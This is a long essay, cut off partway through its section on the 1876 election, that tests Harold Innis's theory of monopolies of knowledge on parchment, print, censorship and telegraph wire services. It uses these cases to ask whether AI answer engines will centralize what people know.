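# Will AI answer engines centralize knowledge? Harold Innis's theory tested on past and present media

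## Innis's theory of media and monopolies of knowledge

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis (1894–1952) used the term "monopoly of knowledge" for the control that a group has over what a society knows when it commands the society's dominant medium of communication or the skill of using that medium. Innis argued that such a monopoly grows rigid over time and that a new medium, usually from outside the group's reach, eventually breaks it. He drew his examples from clay tablets, papyrus, parchment, paper, print and radio.

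The theory has found new readers since companies began to offer answer engines, AI systems that reply to a question with a written answer instead of a ranked list of links. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity work this way, and Google shows similar answers, called AI Overviews, on its search pages. A small number of companies build the models behind these products. If people come to learn most of what they know from them, those companies may hold the kind of position Innis described, and the range of what people know may narrow. Alternatively, rival models may multiply, or the answers may send readers to many separate sources.

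Innis grew up on an Ontario farm, fought in the First World War and studied at the University of Chicago. Carey, in *Space, Time, and Communications*, places him there while the sociologist Robert Park and the philosopher George Herbert Mead were on the faculty. Many Chicago scholars of that time came to think that the mass media had first created a public and then endangered rational debate within it. Innis made his name in Toronto with studies of the fur trade and the cod fisheries, and turned to communication only in his last decade. In May 1947 he gave an address, "Minerva's Owl", to the Royal Society of Canada. It baffled the audience, according to Nicholas Carr's essay *The Tyranny of Now*, in The New Atlantis. A year later Innis gave six lectures at Oxford, and Buxton, in *Reading Empire and Communications*, traces how they became the book *Empire and Communications* (1950). "Minerva's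 Owl" opens *The Bias of Communication* (1951), the collection that gives the fullest statement of the theory, published the year before Innis died.

Patterson's *Harold Innis and the Writing of History* argues that Innis's late work continued his earlier work, though many readers saw it as a change of subject. In Innis's day "communications" still meant transport, and he had come to think of rivers, railways and trade goods as media, alongside newspapers and books. In effect, he asked the same questions about clay tablets that he had asked about beaver pelts: what they weighed, how far they could travel, and who controlled the supply.

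### The bias of a medium

Innis used "bias" to mean a medium's tendency to carry knowledge better over time or over distance. Stone and clay are durable, so they carry knowledge over time, but they are heavy and hard to transport. Papyrus and paper are light enough to carry knowledge over distance but perish sooner. He thought that long use of one medium would "to some extent" determine what kind of knowledge a society passes on, and would tilt the society toward either continuity and religion or territory and administration.

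The terms are relative. Patterson stresses that Innis assigned a medium's bias according to its setting. Carr's essay in The New Atlantis gives the example of the daily newspaper, which readers throw out by evening but libraries keep for reference.

Innis thought a monopoly of knowledge could be decentralized. In a passage of *Empire and Communications* that *Ubiquitous Media and Monopolies of Knowledge* (Comor, 2017) quotes at length, he linked durable media with decentralization and hierarchical institutions, and light media with centralization and less hierarchical government. Because papyrus is easy to transport, a ruler can send orders to a distant province and get reports back, so administration gathers at the capital, as it did in Rome. Clay is hard to move, and Innis thought it encouraged the growth of scattered small city-states in Sumer, each with a temple whose priests knew how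 to write. Those priests held a steeply hierarchical monopoly that had no single centre.

How many people control knowledge is therefore a separate question from whether they control it from one place. An answer engine's text weighs nothing and arrives anywhere at once, which puts it at the lightest end of Innis's scale. Under his theory, we would expect such a medium to lead to central administration, but not necessarily to a single owner, since several centres can compete.

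Innis thought societies were most stable when two competing media balanced each other. In his account, the Byzantine Empire kept this balance until 1453, with a church that relied on parchment and a bureaucracy that relied on papyrus. He found his clearest example of a monopoly of knowledge in Western Europe, where little offset parchment and the church.

### How monopolies form, harden and break

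Innis borrowed the word monopoly from economics and used it much as economists do, to mean control of a supply. He also wrote of oligopolies of knowledge, in which a few groups share control. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had written that the best test of truth is whether a thought can win acceptance in the competition of the market. Innis answered in the last lines of "Minerva's Owl" that monopoly and oligopoly appear in this market as in others.

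Control of knowledge could rest on writing materials or on the skill of writing. Innis credited the libraries of the early medieval Arab states partly to their holding both papyrus and paper. In Mesopotamia, control rested on skill. Pressing the wedge-shaped signs of cuneiform into damp clay took intensive training, so the temples that gave the training also kept the accounts and worked out the calendar. A difficult script protects the position of the people who have mastered it. Egypt kept its picture-writing even though it had abundant papyrus, which was light and convenient. Innis attributed this to the conservative influence of religion.

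Comor adds that control extends to how people interpret information as well as which information they get, so even a society's radicals may think in the monopoly's terms. Comor also argues that a medium everyone uses does not create a monopoly by itself, although a monopoly would be hard to sustain without such a medium.

Innis argued that monopolies of knowledge harden because specialists write for one another while ordinary speech changes. At the great library that Egypt's Greek rulers kept in Alexandria, scholars wrote for readers who had read all the existing books, and few others could follow them. Hebrew became a learned language while the people spoke Aramaic. In Egypt the spoken language drifted away from the written one, and Innis even said that a monopoly built on a difficult script resisted change until it brought the empire down.

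The challenge then comes from what Innis called the margin, a place or group beyond the monopoly's reach. People there have no long training in the old system to protect, and they often have a practical need that it serves badly. Phoenician merchants wanted concise records for a large sea trade. Semitic peoples in touch with Egypt had already borrowed its simplest signs and dropped the complicated ones, and the Phoenician alphabet reduced writing to 22 consonants. The Greeks, who lived across the sea and had a strong tradition of recitation, turned five of the letters into vowels. Contact with Egypt mattered as much as distance from it, since the Phoenicians wrote on Egyptian papyrus and their alphabet grew out of Egyptian signs. Comor points out that empires also take ideas and materials from their margins, so a challenge may end up reviving the centre.

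Innis contrasted all written monopolies with the oral tradition, by which he meant recitation, debate and teaching by conversation. Speech stays flexible because a listener can object and the speaker can revise. His model was Athens in the fifth century BC, where the alphabet was too simple for any class to monopolize and people still dealt with public matters aloud in the assembly, courts and theatre. He accepted that speech could also be rigid, and acknowledged anthropologists' reports of the strong hold of custom in societies without writing. His one practical proposal at the end of "Minerva's Owl" was for universities to revive live discussion between teachers and students.

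### Parchment and paper in western Europe

Innis's most fully developed example is the shift from papyrus to parchment. The Roman world wrote largely on papyrus, which came from Egypt. Innis argued, with support from the Belgian historian Henri Pirenne, that shipments to the west stopped after the Arab conquests of the seventh century and writers turned to parchment, or prepared animal skin. Any farming district could supply parchment, whereas papyrus had come from one restricted region, and rural monasteries were well placed to use the new material. Parchment also suited the codex, the bound book with pages, which is more compact than a roll and easier to consult.

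Large books were slow to copy, so libraries stayed small, and monks chose what went into them. Copyists had to transfer the old literature from roll to codex by hand, and they favoured scripture and the Church Fathers over pagan authors. Innis called this "a thorough system of censorship", though much of the censorship happened through neglect. Hundreds of religious houses produced books, while Rome held final authority over doctrine. Innis expected a durable medium to combine decentralization and hierarchy in this way.

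Paper came from China, where craftsmen had made it from textiles since the early second century. After the Arabs captured Turkestan in 751, the technique spread west. Baghdad was making paper around the reign of Harun al-Rashid (786–809), and Egypt was using it by the mid-ninth century. Spain produced it in the twelfth century and Italy in the thirteenth. By the end of the fourteenth century, paper in Italy cost one-sixth as much as parchment.

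Paper was made mainly from linen rags, so paper-making settled near cities, which had both the rags and the customers. Writing spread with commerce to people outside the monasteries. Merchants calculated with Arabic numerals, which had come to Europe through Spain and Sicily. Lawyers multiplied, authors began writing in spoken languages instead of Latin, and cathedral schools and universities grew in importance as the monasteries stopped admitting secular students. Aristotle's works reached the universities partly through the libraries of Muslim Spain.

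The Church resisted. In 1199 Pope Innocent III objected to translations that opened the mysteries of the faith to everyone, and the Inquisition and the new preaching orders followed. Parchment remained the material for scripture and the classics, and the price of a good manuscript rose. In the large cities, guilds of copyists took over the monopoly that the monasteries had lost, until printers in Germany, on the edge of the guilds' territory, undercut them.

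Several links in this chain are weak. Later historians have contested Pirenne's picture of a sudden break, and the papal chancery kept writing on papyrus into the eleventh century, long after the supply had supposedly failed. Innis's own dates raise more problems. Christians had adopted the parchment codex centuries before the Arab conquests, and St. Benedict's monastery at Monte Cassino, founded about 520, already treated the preservation of books as a sacred duty. The study of Roman law revived at Bologna at the beginning of the twelfth century and the University of Paris started about 1170, both before Italy made paper and some two centuries before the one-sixth price. Cheap paper therefore cannot have started the movement of learning out of the monasteries. It may well have allowed that movement to grow, a more modest claim than Innis's that fits the dates.

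### Objections to the theory

Critics have often called Innis a technological determinist, someone who believes that tools decide how societies develop. Comor replies that in the passage on durable and light media, Innis writes that materials "emphasize" and "favour" certain arrangements or are "suited to" them, not that they compel anyone. Carr also defends Innis in The New Atlantis, as a realist who never separated technology from economics and politics. Patterson is less sure, and writes that Innis "struggled against his own determinism".

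*The Bias of Communication* contains evidence both for and against reading Innis as a determinist. In the preface he suggested that changes in communication will follow changes in what people pay attention to, which reverses the determinist's order of cause and effect. Elsewhere he credited Greek science, paper and vernacular writing with destroying the Holy Roman Empire, although it formally lasted until 1806. His best defence against the charge of determinism is probably his treatment of China, which implies that paper's effects also depended on script and government. In China, paper and block printing served a learned class for centuries, because the script required thousands of characters and the state paid for reproducing the classics. In Europe, which had a short alphabet and many competing authorities, paper helped to weaken a learned class.

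Innis's loose causal claims are harder to excuse. He joined events with phrases like "was followed by" and "coincided roughly with" and did not explain how one led to the other. Part of the reason, according to Buxton, is that Innis had used primary sources for his books on staples but relied on other scholars' books for the ancient empires, because he was short of time and could not read the ancient scripts. Buxton calls the result a "parade of snippets". The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe reviewed *Empire and Communications* in 1951. He questioned its interpretation of ancient media but praised it for opening an important line of inquiry. Innis conceded that his claims were open to criticism. He added, fairly, that archaeology has its own bias because it studies the objects that happened to survive, but this does not support the claims Childe doubted.

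The theory is also difficult to refute, because it can account for both the survival and the fall of a monopoly. It attributes survival to rigidity and collapse to a challenge from a margin, which the historian can usually identify only afterwards. Innis used the word "medium" broadly. Comor lists coins, chariots, museums, contracts and the price system among Innis's media, and Patterson adds rivers and priesthoods. With so many candidates, some new medium will precede any collapse. Comor therefore warns against using Innis as a template for prediction, and thinks Innis would have wanted hindsight before judging a new technology.

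Innis anticipated some of this. In his preface, he admits that, with an economist's bias, he may have "extended the theory of monopoly to undue limits". He justified this by saying that social scientists should find out how far a tool can be applied, especially when their colleagues were tempted to discard such tools. He was similarly half-apologetic about his fondness for cycles.

### How an answer engine works

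An answer engine is built around a language model. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train one. A program breaks an enormous body of human writing into words or pieces of words and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The finished model holds patterns drawn from those texts, rather than holding the texts as a library does. Farrell and colleagues borrow the comparison with a compressed image file, which keeps the picture but loses detail. They expect such a model to be most accurate on situations common in its training text and least accurate on rare or new ones.

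A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them. People rate the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Written rules and automated graders can do some of this work. Post-training accounts for much of how a model handles disputed questions, when it declines to answer, and how certain it sounds.

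Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. The system searches the web or a private collection, picks out passages that look relevant, and adds them to the question as input for the model. The model writes its answer using those passages and the patterns it learned in training. Some answers link to the pages. Without retrieval, the model has only its training, so it has no information about events after the training text ends.

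A search engine also selects and ranks, but it gives readers a list of links to compare for themselves, while an answer engine gives them a single text with the comparing already done. The companies that run the answer engine or supply its parts have already decided which writing to train it on, which replies to score highly and which pages it can retrieve.

The closest parallel in Innis to AI answer engines is the recopying of papyrus rolls into parchment books, which also converted an older record selectively. But works that no monk copied were usually lost, whereas the web pages behind an AI answer stay online as long as somebody pays to host them.

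### Whether AI is a medium at all

Writers who have applied media theory to these systems disagree about what kind of thing they are. Carr doesn't address this question, since his essay applies Innis's theory to Google's search engine and social media feeds and never mentions AI.

A language model is hard to place on Innis's axis of time and space. *Harold Innis, Empire and AI*, a March 2026 essay by Uzwyshyn, puts it at both ends because training gathers centuries of writing, as an archive does, and the answers go out instantly to anyone, as a broadcast does. Uzwyshyn argues that no earlier medium combined the two, and that the few organizations that can afford to train the largest models form a new class of scribes. The comparison to broadcasting is sound, but the comparison to an archive confuses the age of the contents with the durability of the medium. Developers replace their models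 every year or two, and most answers are not used again after someone reads them, so the medium is light by Innis's definition. Uzwyshyn also writes as though AI answers never point to a source, which is wrong for engines that use retrieval and show their links.

Language models pass ideas from one person to another, but the ideas' authors have little say over whether they arrive or in what words. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who asks a bot for help with a cover letter. The applicant is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies. Retrieval makes the connection more direct, since a page published in the morning can turn up in an answer the same afternoon. Seth Godin, who writes on marketing, denied in March 2025 that a language model is a communications medium. He argued in *Across and within*, on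 Seth's Blog, that nobody can put a new idea directly into Claude and have it carry the message to another person, and that the system's real use is to help people "go within, not across". That describes a private conversation well enough, but it leaves out where the model got its material.

Farrell and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy as "cultural and social technologies". These technologies let people use information that others have gathered, and they reorganize it in the process. A market price, for instance, reduces many facts about production to one number and loses nearly all the detail. Farrell and colleagues contrast such technologies with intelligent agents and insist that large models are not agents. That claim has dated since March 2025, because developers now set the same models to carry out long tasks on their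 own. The comparison with prices and bureaucracies has held up better. It is also close to Innis, who, as Comor shows, regarded the price system as a medium that had come to limit what people could easily imagine.

In *Answer engines and other communication partners*, the sociologist Esposito argues that answer engines change who replies to the user. Through Google Search, people communicate with whoever wrote the pages it lists, but with an answer engine they communicate with the engine itself, which often produces a reply that no person had formulated before. Esposito attributes the intelligence to the people who wrote the training text and the users who frame the questions, and does not conclude that the machine understands anything.

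This distinction matters for a theory of monopoly. A reader who consults twenty pages through a search engine has one intermediary but up to twenty authors to weigh against each other. With an answer engine, the same reader may deal only with the engine. The exchange looks like a return of Innis's oral tradition, since a user can question a chatbot but not a book. However, an objection typed into a chat changes only that chat, unless the developer later trains on it, whereas everyone present in the Athenian assembly heard an objection raised there.

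An answer engine counts as a medium by Innis's broad standard, which included rivers and priesthoods, but not by Godin's. Whether it is called a medium matters little, because somebody selects the material and shapes the wording under each of these descriptions.

### Five tests for a monopoly of knowledge

The five tests here are an interpretation of Innis's work, since he left no checklist himself. They are meant to address the complaint that nothing could refute him, so each is a question whose answer could be yes or no. A medium may meet some tests and fail others.

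1. Control by few. How many independent owners, or people with the necessary skill, decide what the medium carries? The temple scribes of Egypt and Babylonia are the model. The size of the audience is no evidence either way. Nor does it matter for this test whether the controllers sit in one office or in hundreds of abbeys, which is the separate question of centralization.

2. Dependence as alternatives wither. Do older ways of finding things out lose their supplies, their income or their practised users, so that people could not easily go back? The end of papyrus in the west would be a case, had it come as abruptly as Innis believed. Popularity alone does not meet this test, because people may use a new medium heavily and keep the old ones in good repair.

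3. Narrowing of what is known. Does the range of works, claims and viewpoints in circulation shrink? The monks' neglect of pagan authors is Innis's example. The fair comparison is with what people actually read under the previous medium, since libraries and search pages leave things out too.

4. Resistance to correction. When the dominant account is wrong or out of date, can people outside the controlling group get it changed, and how long does that take? Innis saw rigidity in scripts and learned languages that had lost touch with ordinary speech, and valued debate because it lets others answer back. Errors as such prove nothing here, as every medium carries some.

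5. Room for rivals. Can people outside the monopoly get the materials and skills to build something different, and can users move to it? The Phoenicians had papyrus, a set of signs to simplify and customers for the result. A yes on this test counts against a lasting monopoly. It does not rule out a new one, since the copyists' guilds took over in the cities once the monasteries had lost their hold.

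## Printing: how one monopoly broke and others formed

Innis thought the high price of parchment manuscripts gave people a reason to look for a mechanical way of copying. The goldsmith Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press around 1450 at Mainz in Germany, where the copyists' guilds had no power.

Printing with movable type drew on several crafts. A workman cut each letter on a steel punch, struck the punch into softer metal to make a mould, and cast as many copies as the printer needed. The printer arranged the letters into a page, inked them with an oil-based ink adapted from painting, and pressed paper against them. The printer then took the page apart and reused the letters. All the letters had to be the same height, so the metal had to shrink evenly as it cooled. *A Legendary Work Appears in Print* (Kuhns, 2023) quotes a recipe for the metal from Innis's unfinished history of paper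 and printing, which lists 80% lead, 15% antimony and 5% tin.

### How the press spread

Printing a Bible tied up a lot of money before the first copy sold, and one town could rarely buy the whole print run. Printers therefore moved in search of customers and changed their products as they went. In Italy they dropped the heavy German lettering for roman type, printed Greek classics, and used compact italic type for books small enough to carry. In England William Caxton printed mainly in English because the market for books in the classical languages was poor.

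Printers eventually worked through the stock of old manuscripts and needed new texts. Innis says writers in the spoken languages could not yet produce large books, so they wrote pamphlets on current disputes. He gives little evidence that they lacked the ability. He is more convincing when he explains the commercial advantages of pamphlets, which were quick to print, travelled easily and returned the printer's money sooner. Martin Luther and his followers used pamphlets and a German Bible to reach people who knew no Latin, and the Church lost its exclusive hold on scripture.

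Innis also noticed that printing spread fastest in Germany and Italy, where many small states shared power and the cathedral was less dominant. He regarded cathedrals as a rival medium, which had taught people through buildings and images. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports that by 1500 printers had worked in 205 cities, including 16% of the historic cities in Germany and 14% of those in Italy, compared with 11% in France, 9% in Spain and 2% in England.

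These figures fit Innis's pattern, but Dittmar explains part of it differently. The method of casting type was a trade secret, and the first known full description was published in 1540. Most early printers had learned it in Mainz or from someone trained there, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses first. Dittmar also found no significant link between presses and nearby paper mills, which weakens Innis's suggestion that plentiful paper drew printers to Italy.

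### How long Latin lasted

Latin remained the main language of print for decades after the press arrived. Dittmar reports that 72% of the books printed between 1450 and 1500 were in Latin. Even in the decade before the Reformation, only a third of printed works were in a spoken language, according to Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023) in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*.

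Binzel and colleagues compared cities that became Protestant with cities that stayed Catholic, before and after Luther circulated his theses in 1517. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. Over the next ten years, religious printing in the vernacular rose by 50% in the Protestant cities relative to the Catholic ones. Printing on other subjects also rose, by a relative 26% over three decades. Catholic cities printed more in the vernacular too, especially those near a Protestant city, which suggests that they were responding to religious competition.

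But Latin works outnumbered vernacular ones again towards the end of the century, and the lasting shift to German came only in the mid-seventeenth century. For nearly seventy years, the press had mostly made Latin works cheaper, and Latin began to lose its place when a religious movement had a reason to address people who did not read it.

### Licensing in England and the Catholic Index

Governments soon found ways to control the new trade. The English Crown worked through the London guild of printers and booksellers, the Stationers' Company, which received a royal charter in 1557. With few exceptions, only its members could print. Its officers could search workshops and seize illegal books, and a member who entered a title in the company's register gained the sole right to print it. This arrangement let the Crown police printing at little expense and protected the leading booksellers from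 competitors.

A 1586 decree confined printing to London and one press each at Oxford and Cambridge universities. Another, in 1637, allowed only about twenty master printers. Official licensers also had to approve books before publication. This system broke down in the Civil War, but Parliament restored much of it and passed the last Licensing Act in 1662. The Act expired in the spring of 1695, though Innis dates its lapse to 1694. Political parties then wanted writers, and Joseph Addison, Jonathan Swift and Daniel Defoe wrote for them. Printers could also set up legally in provincial towns.

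The Catholic Church tried to control books across borders. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) traces its lists of forbidden books back to one the University of Paris published in 1544. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559, and the Council of Trent, which led the Church's response to Protestantism, produced a revised version in 1564. One part named heretics and banned everything they had written or would ever write. Another listed particular books by authors still in the Church, and a third dealt with anonymous works. People who kept forbidden books risked excommunication and the loss of their property.

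The Church's treatment of the astronomer Nicolaus Copernicus illustrates the change. Senior clergy had encouraged him to publish his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, and in 1543 it was considered a legitimate hypothesis. But the Church condemned the theory in 1616 and kept his work on the Index into the nineteenth century. Blasutto and de la Croix note that the Index even included several works by Jacobus Hyacinthus Serry, a Dominican professor at Padua who belonged to the body that ran it.

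### How French paper came back as books

France suppressed Protestant printing, and many scholars and printers left, first for Geneva and later for Holland. The French state also wanted to produce and export more paper. Innis thought these two policies worked against each other. Censorship reduced the demand for paper in France, so more of it was exported at low prices. Printers in the Netherlands and Geneva used it for books that French censors had banned, and smugglers took the books into France.

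This is one of the clearest mechanisms in Innis's work because each step gives somebody a reason to act. But he doesn't support it with prices or quantities, so we can't tell how much cheap paper mattered compared with readers' demand for banned books.

He also calls these places free, but Geneva burned the theologian Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553 and condemned Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Social Contract* in 1762. Authors needed only a place whose rules differed from those at home, much as a user today may download an open-weight model from a country with different restrictions. Publishers could also evade censorship within France. The publishers of the *Encyclopédie*, which Innis gives as an example, printed most of it in Paris, with quiet help from Malesherbes, the official in charge of the book trade.

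### Newspaper taxes and The Times

After licensing ended in England, newspapers still paid heavy taxes. Innis argued that the taxes on paper and advertising favoured the monopoly of The Times until the middle of the nineteenth century. He does not explain why, but the likely reason is that taxes made a cheap newspaper almost impossible to sell at a profit. The Times had many advertisers, wealthy readers who could pay the high price, and enough sales to justify expensive machinery such as the steam-powered press it had used since 1814.

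Parliament abolished the advertisement tax in 1853, the stamp tax on newspapers in 1855 and the paper tax in 1861. The number of newspapers and their sales then grew rapidly. The Daily Telegraph, which started in 1855 and soon cost a penny, outsold The Times within a few years.

In the United States, where the Constitution protected the press, large numbers of newspapers competed while The Times dominated London. American publishers could use the same kinds of machine, so technology alone cannot explain the difference. Innis even argued that demand from so many American newspapers hastened the adoption of faster presses.

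The taxes were not the only cause, since railways and rising literacy also enlarged the British market. Removing the taxes did not prevent later concentration. By the early twentieth century, owners such as Northcliffe in Britain and Hearst in the United States controlled groups of papers with enormous sales. The case supports only the limited conclusion that a government's rules can determine whether the same medium produces one dominant paper or many.

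### What presses did for cities

Economists have since tested parts of this history with records Innis did not have. Dittmar asked whether cities with a press by 1500 prospered more than similar cities without one. Income figures do not exist for most of them, so he used population growth as a sign of prosperity. He controlled for each city's size, political institutions and access to rivers and the sea.

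The printing cities had grown no faster than others before 1500. Over the following century they grew by an extra 21% or so (0.19 log points), while the average city grew by about 31%.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway. To account for this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, which affected which cities got a press early but had no clear relation to their growth before printing. This gave a larger effect, 0.58 log points, or 78%. When he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead, he found no significant effect. The Mainz estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost no effect to a tripling of city size, so we can be more confident that presses helped than about how much.

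The benefit was also concentrated in ports. Elsewhere it was small and not statistically significant. Dittmar attributes this concentration to printed manuals that taught merchants arithmetic, bookkeeping and how to calculate interest.

Transport costs help to explain why the benefits stayed local. Printed sheets were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and carrying books about 360 km between Lyons and Poitiers added 20% to the price. Reprinting a text locally was often cheaper than shipping copies. Books were heavy enough to keep production spread over many towns, even though paper counts as a light medium in Innis's theory. Distance doesn't protect local producers of AI answers in this way.

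### Competition among printers

Europe had many presses, but a town might have only one. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) examines how competition affected what printers produced between 1454 and 1600. An earlier draft, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), counts more than 295,000 publications and finds that nearly 40% of printing cities had a single firm, while about a fifth had five or more. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and established printers often agreed not to compete.

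A lively city may attract both more printers and more radical ideas, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other. Dittmar and Seabold therefore looked at what happened when a printer died, because a death removed an established owner for reasons unrelated to local demand. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar reports that the firm's output fell sharply, but new firms entered and the city's market stayed more competitive afterwards.

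Dittmar and Seabold's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* reports that cities with more competing printing firms in 1517 went on to print more Protestant work. Innis's account leaves out this competition. He explained the Reformation's success mainly by the arrival of the press and the weakness of central authority, but a town with one cautious printer could have a press and still print little that was new. The data record editions, and print runs survive for only a few hundred of them, so we cannot tell how many copies people bought.

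### Censorship and Italian scholarship

Italy had presses in 56 cities by 1500, more than any other country in Dittmar's count, but its scholarship later declined. Blasutto and de la Croix gathered records of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted their publications in modern library catalogues, and checked their names against the Index of Forbidden Books. The median scholar had 93 publications, including later editions, among those active in 1470–1539, and 27 among those active in 1680–1749. Between the same two periods, the median in Great Britain and Ireland rose from 77 to 137.

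At first the censors mostly caught the leading authors. Among scholars active in 1470–1539, the median censored author had nearly 1,200 publications. By 1680–1749 the median had fallen to about 170, and the share of scholars who were censored had fallen from 11% to 5%. Blasutto and de la Croix think talented people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

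To estimate the total loss, they built a model in which writers learn from the books of the previous generation. Let r be the ratio of books that challenge Church doctrine to books that conform to it, and let β be the share of challenging books that censors remove. Their equations reduce to a simple rule:

r in the next generation = (1 − β) × r²

The ratio is squared because a larger supply of challenging books has two effects. Writers find more of them to read, and the best ones they find are better, so the next generation's books improve as well. Without censorship, challenging books gain ground once they make up more than half the total. In the model, their share was 52% just before the Index, a ratio of 1.08, which would have grown to 1.17 in the next generation. The estimated censorship rate of 18% lowers that to 0.96, and the ratio keeps falling in later generations.

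In the full model, the share drops to 29% by 1680–1749, but without censorship it would have risen to 62%. Average output per scholar, on a logarithmic scale, would also have been 43% higher without censorship. About half the loss came from the missing books and half from people choosing safer work. Italy's economic decline had about a quarter as much effect.

These results depend heavily on the starting point. Censorship at 18% raises the tipping point from 50% to about 55%, so it reverses the trend only if the initial share lies between those two numbers. Blasutto and de la Croix did not observe that share directly but inferred it by fitting the model to the data. The model roughly reproduces Britain's record when they remove censorship and start from a lower level of knowledge, which counts in its favour. The evidence for a decline among Italy's best scholars is strong, but the 43% is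 better read as illustrating how much imperfect censorship could do.

### Whether print made knowledge reliable

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for print's effect on learning in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes add mistakes whenever they copy, so a text gets worse as it spreads. A printer produces hundreds of copies of the same page, which lets readers in different countries compare them, send in corrections and later buy a better edition. Eisenstein called this fixity and believed it allowed knowledge to accumulate. The young astronomer Tycho Brahe, for instance, could compare printed tables based on Ptolemy with others based on Copernicus and find that neither matched the sky.

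Adrian Johns disagreed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Early printers corrected pages mid-run, so copies of the same edition differed, and pirates reprinted books without the author's knowledge. Readers had to decide whether to trust each printer or bookseller. Johns argued that people had to make print reliable, through institutions such as the Stationers' register and the Royal Society, which set up its own procedures for recording discoveries and approving books. The Stationers' Company, which restricted the English book trade, therefore also helped readers know which edition was genuine.

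Johns is right that the printing press did not guarantee reliable texts, since pirates used it too. But Eisenstein's argument explains how readers could catch errors. In 1631 the royal printers produced a Bible that left out the word "not" from the commandment against adultery. The mistake appeared in copy after copy, so people could point to the same line, and the authorities fined the printers and tried to recall the edition. Correcting the error required both a shared text and an institution with the power to act. Answer engines often do not provide a shared text, because two people who ask the same question may get different wording.

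### Printing on the five tests

No single group controlled printing across Europe, so printing as a whole fails the test of control by a few. Individual places could pass it, including England under the Stationers' Company and the many towns with one printer. People also didn't depend entirely on print. It took over most of the copyists' trade, but people could still write by hand and talk. Innis noted that when the English authorities suppressed printed news in the seventeenth century, handwritten newsletters and coffee-house discussion replaced it.

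The range of available knowledge grew in most of Europe. Binzel and colleagues report from related work that the move from Latin to spoken languages brought in a wider variety of authors and subjects. Italy under the Index is the main exception in the evidence here, and it also had the worst record of correcting errors. Catholic astronomers could not openly teach that the Earth moves, even after Protestant countries had accepted it.

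The strongest protection against a lasting monopoly was the chance for rivals to set up business. A printer banned in one country could often work in another, if paper was available there and smugglers could reach the readers. Governments could limit competition by restricting supplies. The English decree of 1637 allowed only four type-founders in the country, so even a printer with money and customers had few places to buy type.

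## The telegraph and the wire services

Nineteenth-century American publishers could buy a press, type and paper, but hardly any could pay for a steady supply of news from distant cities. Wire services, also called news agencies, gathered that news, wrote reports and sent them by telegraph to many newspapers, which printed them beside their own local stories. Readers of different papers in different towns could therefore see the same words about Congress on the same morning. Wire services are the closest earlier medium to an answer engine, since one company's model can generate the text that people read in many products.

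### One report for many papers

American editors copied one another long before the telegraph. A postal law of 1792 let them exchange newspapers for free, and country papers filled their columns with clippings. In the early 1840s, a typical paper in the Midwest or the South printed Washington news one to two weeks late, according to *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage and Political Participation* (Wang, 2023).

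Samuel Morse opened the first American telegraph line, between Washington and Baltimore, in May 1844, and private companies had extended the network to 12,000 miles by 1850. A line cost about $150 a mile to build, less than a good road. But sending ten words from Pittsburgh to Washington cost 50 cents, ten times the postage on a one-sheet letter. Wang notes that only daily papers, most of them in big cities, could afford these rates, so small weeklies kept copying from the dailies.

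Newspapers could reduce their costs by sharing telegraph news. If a report costs $60 to gather and send, six papers that share it pay $10 each. Innis writes that six competing New York papers began to pool their telegraph news in 1848. They cut their costs further by selling the news to papers in Philadelphia and Baltimore. Their partnership became the Associated Press (AP).

The same economics discouraged newcomers. Bakker stresses in *Trading Facts* that a news agency had to spend heavily to set up its network, could not recover that money if it failed, and had high running costs even with few customers. As late as 1945, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a finding that no newspaper could afford to collect the world's news by itself.

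Each AP member gained when papers in other towns joined and shared the costs. But a member lost its advantage if a competing paper in its own town joined, because local readers could get the same news from either. The AP therefore admitted distant papers easily and let members keep out local competitors. An extra copy of a report cost very little, so only the members' rules kept reports scarce.

### The alliance with Western Union

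Western Union bought its main rivals in 1866. Osborne, in *Western Union absorbs US Telegraph*, calls the result a virtual monopoly. Shaw (1967), in *News Bias and the Telegraph*, cites a congressional committee's claim that by the late 1860s the company carried 90% of all telegrams and controlled 93% of the country's telegraph wire.

Midwestern papers depended on New York for market reports and paid heavily for them. Joseph Medill of the Chicago Tribune called the AP "a most pernicious and crushing monopoly". In November 1866 the AP dismissed its agent Daniel Craig, who set up a rival agency with Western Union's support. The midwestern papers made him the general agent of their own group, the Western Associated Press. The New York group responded by tightening its hold on Washington and financial news and on its European suppliers. But it needed news from the interior, and Western Union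 found it could not run two full services. In January 1867 the two groups agreed to exchange news and send all of it over Western Union's lines.

The agreement shut out rivals in both industries. A competing telegraph company could not carry AP news, and the AP forbade its members to buy from a competing agency. Blondheim, in *News over the Wires*, treats the AP as the first nationwide monopoly in American private business, and Western Union as the first in industry. The historian Cameron Blevins, in notes on the book, adds that the AP's monopoly was not necessarily complete or stable, because the AP had to keep negotiating with Western Union and its own western members.

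The average telegram cost about $1.05 in 1868 and 31 cents in 1900. The alliance evidently did not stop prices from falling, though competition might have lowered them faster. It more clearly harmed publishers whom the AP refused to admit.

### The election of 1876

The best-known accusation against the alliance concerns the presidential election of 1876. The Democrat Samuel Tilden won more votes, but the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes became president after a dispute mainly over the returns from three southern states. In a popular account reprinted by Dialogic (2013), Tim Wu calls Hayes "Western Union's man" and claims that the company and the AP wanted him in office.

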